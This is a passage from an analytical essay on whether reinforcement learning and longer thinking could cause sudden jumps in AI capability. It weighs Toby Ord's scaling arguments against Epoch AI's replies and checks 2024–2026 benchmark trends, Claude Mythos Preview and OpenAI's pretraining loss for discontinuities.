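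Progress is uneven even between the two fields where RL works best, software and maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) calculated a separate version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for each. Across most generations, Anthropic's Claude models have done better on software than their general score would predict, and worse on maths. The gap in maths may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within a point of their general score. Different training priorities are an obvious possible explanation. Because the index compares models with each other, it can't be used to tell whether AI as a whole is further ahead in software than in a field such as negotiation.

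### A jump in only a few domains

A sudden jump in one field barely raises a general measure of capability. If maths makes up a tenth of an index and every field normally improves at the same rate, ten years of progress in maths overnight would raise the index by only as much as one normal year does. The Epoch Capabilities Index isn't a simple average, but it would also understate such a jump.

The effect on most jobs would be limited for a similar reason. Suppose AI becomes 100 times as fast as people at some of the tasks in a job, and people still do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job gets done about twice as fast if those tasks used to take up half of the working time, and about nine times as fast if they took up 90%. Because the remaining work limits the overall speedup, an economy-wide jump would require AI to improve at nearly everything, including work that is hard to grade.

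Some fields have very little work that is hard to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, and an attempt to break into a computer system either succeeds or fails. If RL suddenly mastered finding and exploiting software flaws, the general capability index might rise by a few months' worth of progress while defenders faced attacks they had expected years later. A government that wants early warning would have to track such fields separately and use tests that give partial credit, because the pass rate may stay near zero and then rise sharply.

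## Whether cost and diminishing returns rule out a jump

Reinforcement learning (RL) may be able to build new skills, but Toby Ord thinks the compute will soon cost too much. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) makes four claims: most of the gain from early reasoning models came from longer thinking, RL gives poor returns, RL was cheap only because labs had spent so little on it, and longer thinking costs money every time somebody uses the model. If all four are right, labs have had one burst of cheap progress and can't repeat it.

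### How much of the gain came from longer thinking

Training an ordinary model to reason improves its answers at a given number of tokens and also teaches it to make good use of many more. In an October 2025 essay, Ord tried to separate these two effects. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an earlier model, often called Sonnet 3.6, that he assumed was its starting point. Epoch AI had tested the reasoning model at several thinking lengths, and its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against length on a logarithmic axis. The older model's score was slightly below that line. Ord counted the gap as the gain from RL at equal length, and the rise along the line as the gain from longer thinking.

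| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the last 28 of the 34 points required chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

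The two effects in this split depend on each other. The older model could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use the extra length. Ord accepts this, and says that making long chains useful may be RL's most important legacy. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, adds that RL has let models do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute, including many of METR's. But it agrees that the newer models do them largely by producing longer outputs. So the table is a poor guide to how much RL matters, but it supports Ord's narrower point that users had to pay for longer thinking to get most of the benefit. The table covers only one developer's first reasoning model.

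This claim does little to rule out a jump, because a model that learns to use chains of thought 30 times as long can deliver the whole gain in a single release.

### The exchange rate between training and thinking

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a pair of charts of the model's scores on the AIME maths competition. One plots the score against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes that span a factor of about 100, and in both the points lie close to a straight line. Ord read off the slopes:

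| What OpenAI increased 100-fold | Score before | Score after | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute | 20% | 80% | 30 |
| RL compute | 33% | 66% | about 16 |

The RL line is about half as steep. To go from 20% to 80% along it would take roughly four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute, where test-time compute needs only 100 times. If multiplying RL compute by $R$ gives the same gain as multiplying test-time compute by $T$, then

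$$T \approx \sqrt{R}.$$

Ten times as much RL is therefore worth about three times as many tokens of thought.

Ord checked this against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows o1 and o3 during training, over a 10,000-fold range of RL compute. Scores on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15 to 16 points per tenfold increase, which matches the o1 chart. The rule also implies that o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, should match o1's scores with a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's comparison of the two models shows roughly this reduction. If o3 also had improvements unrelated to RL, then RL contributed even less than the rule implies.

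GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores on tests of software and science. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it had, so the comparison can't test the rule.

Epoch AI objects that Ord estimates slopes from a handful of points, on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. The complaint about the axes is not very strong, since OpenAI later released a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor of 100. A better objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which a newer recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO per tenfold increase in compute. Ord's RL line is half as steep as his line for test-time compute, so doubling its slope would make the two equal. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or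 o3, so it doesn't show that any leading lab has achieved such an improvement. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of the bill, and it has had a strong reason since.

Ord also converts his rate into generations of models, and here the numbers get much shakier. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two older estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much test-time compute. By the square-root rule, matching that with RL takes

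$$1{,}000^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

times as much RL compute. One of the two estimates comes from board games, and errors in a calculation like this compound. In terms of exponents, Ord has $100^{1.5 \times 2} = 100^3$. If the true exponents were 1.2 and 1.5 instead of 1.5 and 2, the answer would be $100^{1.8}$, or about 4,000. Neither exponent would have been badly wrong, yet the result would be 250 times smaller.

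The rate may also be too high. Khatri and colleagues found that gains from RL follow an S-shaped curve that flattens, so if the recipe stays the same, later tenfold increases would add less than earlier ones.

### Why reinforcement learning was cheap at first

Suppose a lab spends $r$ times as much compute on RL as on pretraining. If it then increases RL tenfold and leaves pretraining alone, its total training compute grows by a factor of

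$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}.$$

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase in RL | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

According to Ord's rule, each of these increases gives the same gain as thinking about three times as long. In the first row, a lab gets that gain for 9% more training compute. For a company with millions of users, this is much cheaper than tripling the cost of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same gain requires 5.5 times the total training compute.

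In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training on its Grok 4 model. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite at that point but probably close. He estimated that labs had by then increased RL compute about a million-fold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by roughly a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the same size as the original, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. Ord therefore expected "another jump or two" from RL after GPT-5, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

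Outsiders know little about how much compute labs have used for RL. In a 2025 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that RL used about 20% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek's R1, under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The two lower figures are misleading because Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models. From R1's level, a tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by 2.5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions.

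The table's logic is hard to dispute, whatever the exact shares were. But it shows only where RL stops being nearly free. A lab with enough money can keep scaling RL past that point, and a lab that finds a better algorithm regains some room to scale cheaply.

### Costs that recur with every use

Training is a one-off cost that a company can spread over all its users, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. In an invented example, a company spends $100 million to train a model and $200 million a year to run it. Adding RL worth 10% of the training cost adds a one-time cost of $10 million. If customers then want chains of thought 30 times as long on every question, the yearly running cost rises to $6 billion. Few subscribers who pay $20 a month would pay $600. Most questions don't need the longest chains, so the real increase is smaller, but gaining more customers doesn't reduce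 the increase per customer.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation). They can also write software that produces each token with less computation, buy newer chips, and teach models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that, overall, the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the fast end, a job that an AI can first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

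*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) is a more careful measurement for the same group. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. It fell faster for maths (16 to 19 times) than for game-based puzzles (7 to 10 times). In one extreme case, the price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond dropped 725-fold in under 18 months. The price falls fastest when an ability is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

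If prices fell 13-fold a year, chains of thought 30 times as long would cost no more than the original ones after about 16 months. If prices fell fivefold a year, the same would take just over two years.

These rates may be too high for real work. Distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, as Epoch AI warns. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of about 3-fold and 24-fold a year on two maths tests, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in the price of tokens at fixed performance. For *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, after adjusting for model quality, prices only roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

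Zhu's result and the 13-fold fall can both be true, because an ability that was new last year gets cheap quickly while buyers who keep moving to newer reasoning models keep paying about as much per task. Ord describes the cost of the best results available today, which matters for a jump in what a few well-funded users can do. Whether a jump reaches the whole economy depends more on what the same results will cost later, which Epoch AI describes.

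A smooth fall in price can still have abrupt effects. Suppose a person does a job for $5,000 and an AI can do it for $50,000, so nobody uses the AI. If the AI's price falls 13-fold over the next year, it will cost about $3,800, and every employer who buys that kind of work will have a reason to switch. But AI would become cheaper than people at different times for different jobs, which would spread out the effect on the economy.

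### A burst that happens once

While RL uses only a small share of a lab's compute, the lab can increase RL compute much faster than its total compute. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. At that pace, RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year. The total compute in the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's 2025 forecast. A lab that starts with RL at 1% of the total can keep up the faster pace for about ten months. After that, RL accounts for all of the compute and can grow only as fast as the total.

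Ord's slope gives a rough idea of how sharp the change would be. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, scores on a test like AIME would rise by 45 points a year if compute grew 1,000-fold a year, and by 9 points a year if it grew fourfold. Progress from this source would speed up sharply and then, within a year or so, slow to about a fifth of that rate.

By Ord's conversion, a million-fold increase in RL is equivalent to one GPT generation, or 100 times the pretraining compute. Labs would have needed about 3.3 years to increase pretraining compute that much at fourfold a year. Better methods also drove progress in those years, so the whole burst of RL scaling was equivalent to somewhat less than 3.3 years of progress in ability. Labs also spread it over several releases, which made it look more like a period of fast growth than a jump. If one lab had done it all in secret and released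 only the final model, the public might have seen a jump of a year or two.

The burst can't repeat, because once RL is half of the training budget, there is no large pool of other training compute left to move into it. But different developers can have their bursts at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did once, in late 2025. The blogger asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was the same burst arriving later.

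Something similar could happen in individual fields. Epoch AI notes that much of the work on RL since o1 and o3 has gone into applying it outside maths and code. A field that gets 1% of a lab's RL compute can get ten times as much without the lab buying more chips. So a lab with a flat RL budget could still produce bursts of fast progress in skills it has neglected. The same applies to any future training method that starts with a tiny budget.

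### What happened to training budgets

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that growth in RL compute would slow within about a year if it was within three orders of magnitude of the compute used in the largest training runs. It said progress in reasoning models might slow too, although better data or algorithms could keep it going.

The forecast about compute seems to have been right. R1's RL stage used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months from January 2025, a leading model would have used $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by January 2026 and $6 \times 10^{28}$ by September. Yet Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. That total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that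 Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but they would have needed hundreds of times that to match the old pace.

In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising through 2026, so progress did not slow down along with RL compute. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The biggest weakness in Ord's case is that his exchange rates describe the gains from extra compute with the methods of 2024 and 2025, and labs have kept changing those methods.

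The $10^{26}$ FLOP figure also implies that labs had plenty of money left. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the prices in Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, $10^{26}$ FLOP cost about $200 million, or 0.5% of that yearly spending. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and training other models, and much of it would be hard to redirect. Still, a determined lab could probably afford a run ten times as large, at $2 billion. A run 100 times as large would cost $20 billion, or half of the yearly spending.

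### Which jumps the costs exclude

No lab could make a ten-year jump through spending alone, whether or not Ord's exchange rates are right. Training compute that grows fourfold a year increases by a factor of about a million in ten years. Multiplying a starting cost of $200 million by a million gives $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. If Ord is even roughly right about RL, a lab would also get less for its money from RL than from pretraining.

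A surge in spending could still bring a smaller jump. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, a training run 100 times larger would arrive 3.3 years early. If the lab used the extra compute for RL, Ord's rule suggests the gain would be about the same as from letting the old model think ten times as long, which customers could already pay for. In pretraining, the same 100-fold increase would amount to a full GPT generation. Ord's argument doesn't rule out a jump from pretraining, because he treated pretraining as stalled and it has since started improving again.

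Longer thinking can suddenly make a much stronger AI available to the few users whose problems are worth the price of running it, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed. Hardly anyone else could afford it at first, so the jump can't reach everyone at once.

The argument is weakest against a jump from better methods. By Ord's slope, an algorithm that gets the same results with a tenth of the RL compute is worth about 15 points on a test like AIME. An algorithm that makes the curve steeper can be worth far more. Suppose a new recipe gains 30 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15. If a lab had increased its RL compute 100-fold over some starting level, the new recipe could match the old result with a tenth of the compute. After a million-fold increase, it could do so with a thousandth. The later somebody finds such a recipe, the more compute labs will have to use with it, and the bigger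 the sudden gain could be. The small experiment that Epoch AI cites suggests that recipes can differ this much in slope, but nobody has shown that such a difference lasts over a million-fold range, and the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured suggest that it wouldn't.

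## What the record from 2024 to 2026 shows

Labs have scaled up RL and test-time compute since 2024, so the results can now be checked for jumps. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises 6 ECI points a year and the reasoning line rises 14.

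### A small jump and a large trend break

The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1. The older line had reached only 132.6 by then. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. So the data fit a small jump followed by a trend break, a combination that AI Impacts also found in many past technologies.

By June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the older trend would have been, or roughly three years ahead. About three quarters of that lead came from faster improvement, and the rest came from the initial jump. If both rates continued, the lead would reach ten years in the early 2030s.

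The extra eight points a year are only a rough measure of RL's effect. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes gains from better pretraining and data.

The old rate of 6 points a year is also uncertain, because it averages a year of almost no progress with a year in which progress was nearly as fast as in the reasoning era. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later. Over the next 12 months, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points. Some of the stall may be measurement error, since the 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

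An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also cited a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Progress in non-reasoning models may have sped up first. Alternatively, there may have been a small jump in September, which would look like an earlier break when fitted with two lines that have to meet. The two lines above, extended backwards, cross in February 2024.

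### o1

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on December 17, 2024. It scored 142.7. The best non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was six days old and scored 135.2. At the old rate, o1's lead was worth

$$\frac{142.7 - 135.2}{6} = 1.25 \text{ years.}$$

A discontinuity is measured against the old trend, not against a rival model. The old trend was at about 134.3 that week, so o1 was 8.4 points above it and $D$ was 1.4 years. If the right comparison is the 11 points a year that non-reasoning models gained from early 2024, o1's lead over Gemini shrinks to about eight months.

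The scores are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 124.3 to 136.9 for Gemini. o1's lead is 4 points (eight months at the old rate) between the nearest ends of these intervals and 19 points (more than three years) between the furthest. Neither extreme is likely, because both scores would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions. Comparing separate intervals is crude, and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer method for comparing two models directly.

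Epoch AI calculated a 90% prediction interval for the next record on the trend line for non-reasoning models. In mid-December 2024, that range was 129.0 to 139.2. The lower bound of o1's interval was above 139.2, so o1 probably did depart from the trend.

Three months earlier, nobody could have been confident of that, because o1-mini's score of 136.6 was within the range, which then went up to about 137.7. On this index, the first reasoning models looked like good but unremarkable releases, even though they used the method that would later change the trend.

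o1 was a real discontinuity of a bit over a year of progress, about an eighth of the minimum size that AI Impacts counts as a jump. Part of the gain came from the model thinking for longer.

### Released models since o1

No released model has made a comparable jump since. The table shows how far six of the record-setting models were from the reasoning line, with points converted to weeks at 14 points a year.

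| Model | Released | ECI | Reasoning line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 6 weeks ahead |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 5 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 8 weeks behind |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | on the line |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks ahead |

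None of the 13 record-setting models was more than about six weeks ahead of the fitted trend line. Fitting the line to these same models makes the gaps smaller, but a jump of a year would still stand out.

In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, no released model had beaten Claude Fable 5. The reasoning line had risen to about 165, so the best released model was about ten weeks behind it. That gap is within the normal scatter, but it means the ECI showed no second acceleration by the end of the summer.

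These data are too old to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can be used to test newer models for a jump. In early December 2026, the reasoning line is at 168.8, and nine out of ten new records should score between 165.2 and 175.0. A model would need to score above 175, more than five months ahead of the line, for its score alone to be good evidence of a jump.

The 2024 acceleration also depended on the kind of task. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested four measures for a trend break and found breaks in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent RL hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but a break would also be hard to detect with only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

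### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and many people saw it as a leap in capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd asked whether the model had broken the faster trend that began in 2024. Epoch AI had published no official general score for the model, so Todd relied on outside estimates.

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, often called the AECI. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combines internal and public benchmarks using the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic found that its models improved between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast after the break in the trend as before it, depending on the date it chose for the break.

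One high score at the end of a series tends to produce such a wide range. The ordinary ECI scores of Anthropic's models show why. In each row of the table below, the rate before the break covers the period from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to the model named, and the rate after it covers the period from that model to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
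|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 14 | 44 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 14 | 145 | 10 |

Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Placing the break later spreads this gain over a shorter period, which makes progress seem faster. A ratio of 10 is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic will improve its models next year. The size of the gain, about four months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, is more informative.

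Fable 5 was a jump for Anthropic but hardly one for the field, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored within a point of it in April. When a lab moves from behind the frontier to the front, its customers may see a large improvement even if the general trend hasn't changed.

Greater model size may explain the gain. Mythos and Fable are Anthropic's biggest models, a size above Opus, so a chart that moves from Opus to Mythos includes the effect of size as well as the usual progress. The Opus models released around that time support this explanation. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4.7, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. If a new training method had caused the gain, Opus should have benefited too, unless Anthropic hadn't yet had time to apply it.

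On this account, the jump came from spending more on a bigger model, not from a discovery. The gain also soon reached smaller models. Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, less than a point below Fable 5.

Anthropic's later models make it possible to check whether Mythos Preview was a one-off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up in capabilities was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

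METR's estimate limits how large the Mythos jump could have been. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026. Even if all of that progress had come with Mythos Preview, halfway through the year, the model would have been about 1.5 years ahead of the old trend. The actual lead must have been smaller, because Anthropic's other models improved both before and after Mythos Preview.

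In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tried to separate the jump from the trend break by redrawing METR's chart in several ways, such as with only Opus models or only public models. dprkay accepts METR's case against a jump alone, but thinks a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. With so few points, a steady acceleration and a jump followed by a smaller acceleration are hard to tell apart.

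Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, so $D$ is about 0.6 years, less than o1's general lead. Seven months can still be a long time for people who have to find and patch flaws in old software.

### Gains with little change in pretraining

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect RL or thinking time, so when scores rise at equal loss, most of the gain probably came after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article on measuring capabilities, lists AECI scores that differ slightly from Epoch AI's:

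| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, which came out 11 months apart, loss hardly changed, while the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch AI's. At the old rate of 6 points a year, an 18-point gain would have taken three years, so o3 was about two years ahead of a steady trend from GPT-4o. This would have looked like a two-year jump if OpenAI had not released o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 in between.

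Pretraining also improved models in the same period. GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-4o and had clearly lower loss, beat it by 10 points on Anthropic's index without being trained to reason at length. Less than two months later, o3 scored another 12 points higher, even though its base model predicted text less well. RL and longer thinking had become the more productive way to improve a model, at least for the kinds of task that benchmarks cover.

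Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) Seven of the ten points gained came with 3.7, the only reasoning model of the three.

These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from thinking time. The models in the table changed in both ways, and RL is what makes longer thinking useful, as the earlier analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. Two base models with equal loss on one set of code may also differ in other abilities.

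Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, applied the idea to open-weight models. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came outside pretraining. The result changed little whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

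If the same share applied to the leading labs, about 7 of their 14 points a year would come from RL, longer thinking and other work after pretraining. The remaining 7 would be close to the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning era, which would suggest that labs kept the old source of progress and added a second one of about the same size. But Ivanov isn't sure how well the share transfers to the leading labs. At OpenAI in particular, progress alternated between the two sources.

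### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for almost three years and then improved very quickly. Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two lines to the company's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The differences between models also look tiny in perplexity, which was 2.47 for GPT-4o and 2.40 for GPT-4.5. But *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) finds that loss has tracked practical performance surprisingly well.

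On this measure, the break was larger than anything in the ECI. In the nine months from February to November 2026, a loss that falls by 0.156 a year drops by about 0.117. At the old rate, the same improvement would have taken 5.3 years, so OpenAI was

$$D = \frac{0.117}{0.022} - 0.75 \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

ahead of its old trend. It got there over several models, starting with GPT-5.3, so this was a very sharp trend break and not a single jump. But a 4.6-year lead in nine months leaves little time to react, whatever its shape.

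There are two reasons to doubt the factor of seven. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI itself calls the amount of test text small, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog describes Ord's explanation as possible but unlikely.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is about 5%, or 0.045, higher. This would hide two years of improvement at the old rate. Correcting for it would reduce the acceleration from sevenfold to roughly fourfold, which is still large.

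The test text is also all code from OpenAI. A developer can lower a model's loss on code by putting more code in the pretraining data, without improving the model's knowledge of history or medicine. According to oaoage, one of Anthropic's objections is that changes to the training mix or the test format can change the number. Ivanov found that the type of text made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding comes from other companies' models.

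Even if the figures are right, they may reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and used its large stock of chips for a few bigger runs in quick succession, according to gw, who thinks METR should have discussed this explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together.

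The results for individual models fit gw's account. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss 14 months later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI evidently could build a base model that good but went back to weaker ones in the meantime, presumably because GPT-4.5 was too large to serve cheaply.

If gw is right, the 4.6 years partly reflect an abnormally slow old rate. Averaged over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, and the recent fall only returned OpenAI to that average. Under gw's account, the fall should slow in 2027 as the backlog of improvements runs out. If the cause was instead a better method of research, the fall could continue.

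Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

### Pretraining or RL in 2026

The timing suggests that pretraining was driving OpenAI's progress again in 2026. If so, ECI scores should have risen faster too, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 allow a very rough estimate of how much faster. Between those two models, loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI score rose by about 9 points. At that ratio, the earlier fall in loss of 0.022 a year corresponds to a gain of 7 points a year, close to the 6 points that non-reasoning models gained.

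The exchange rate fits 2026 less well. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, and GPT-5.5's matched GPT-4.5's, so the lower loss should have added about 9 points before any gains from RL. GPT-5.5 scored only 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.2. It came out four and a half months later, and the reasoning trend alone would have added about 5 points in that time, so the better base model did not obviously add anything to the usual rate of progress.

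Perhaps better pretraining adds fewer points once a model can reason, because RL has already supplied some of the same ability. Gains from RL may also have been shrinking, with better pretraining making up for the loss. The exchange rate could overstate the effect of pretraining, since it comes from a single pair of models and OpenAI probably improved other things in GPT-4.5 besides pretraining.

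Most of the fall in loss came after GPT-5.5, too late for Epoch AI's September data to provide much evidence about it. At the same ratio of ECI points to loss, a fall of 0.156 a year would correspond to a gain of nearly 50 ECI points a year. ECI scores have never risen at close to that rate for long, so the GPT-6 models' scores will be a severe test of whether loss predicts general ability.

Some evidence from the autumn points to fast progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to its full title, those abilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes a jump harder to spot.

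Anthropic's acceleration is harder to assign to one stage of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That leaves better methods, which could apply to pretraining, RL or both. METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research, but AI could have helped at either stage.

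Kaplan has published a loss curve for Anthropic, which also falls over time, but only its slope can be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. So nostalgebraist could still be right in suggesting that Anthropic's speed-up was the burst from RL, arriving a year late.

When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choices made in the analysis.

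The evidence that RL and longer thinking raised scores is strongest for 2024 and 2025, when scores rose quickly on nearly unchanged base models. In 2026, pretraining clearly improved at OpenAI, but growth in the ECI had not sped up by September. Anthropic's models probably did start improving faster, for reasons outsiders can't check.

### Unreleased models

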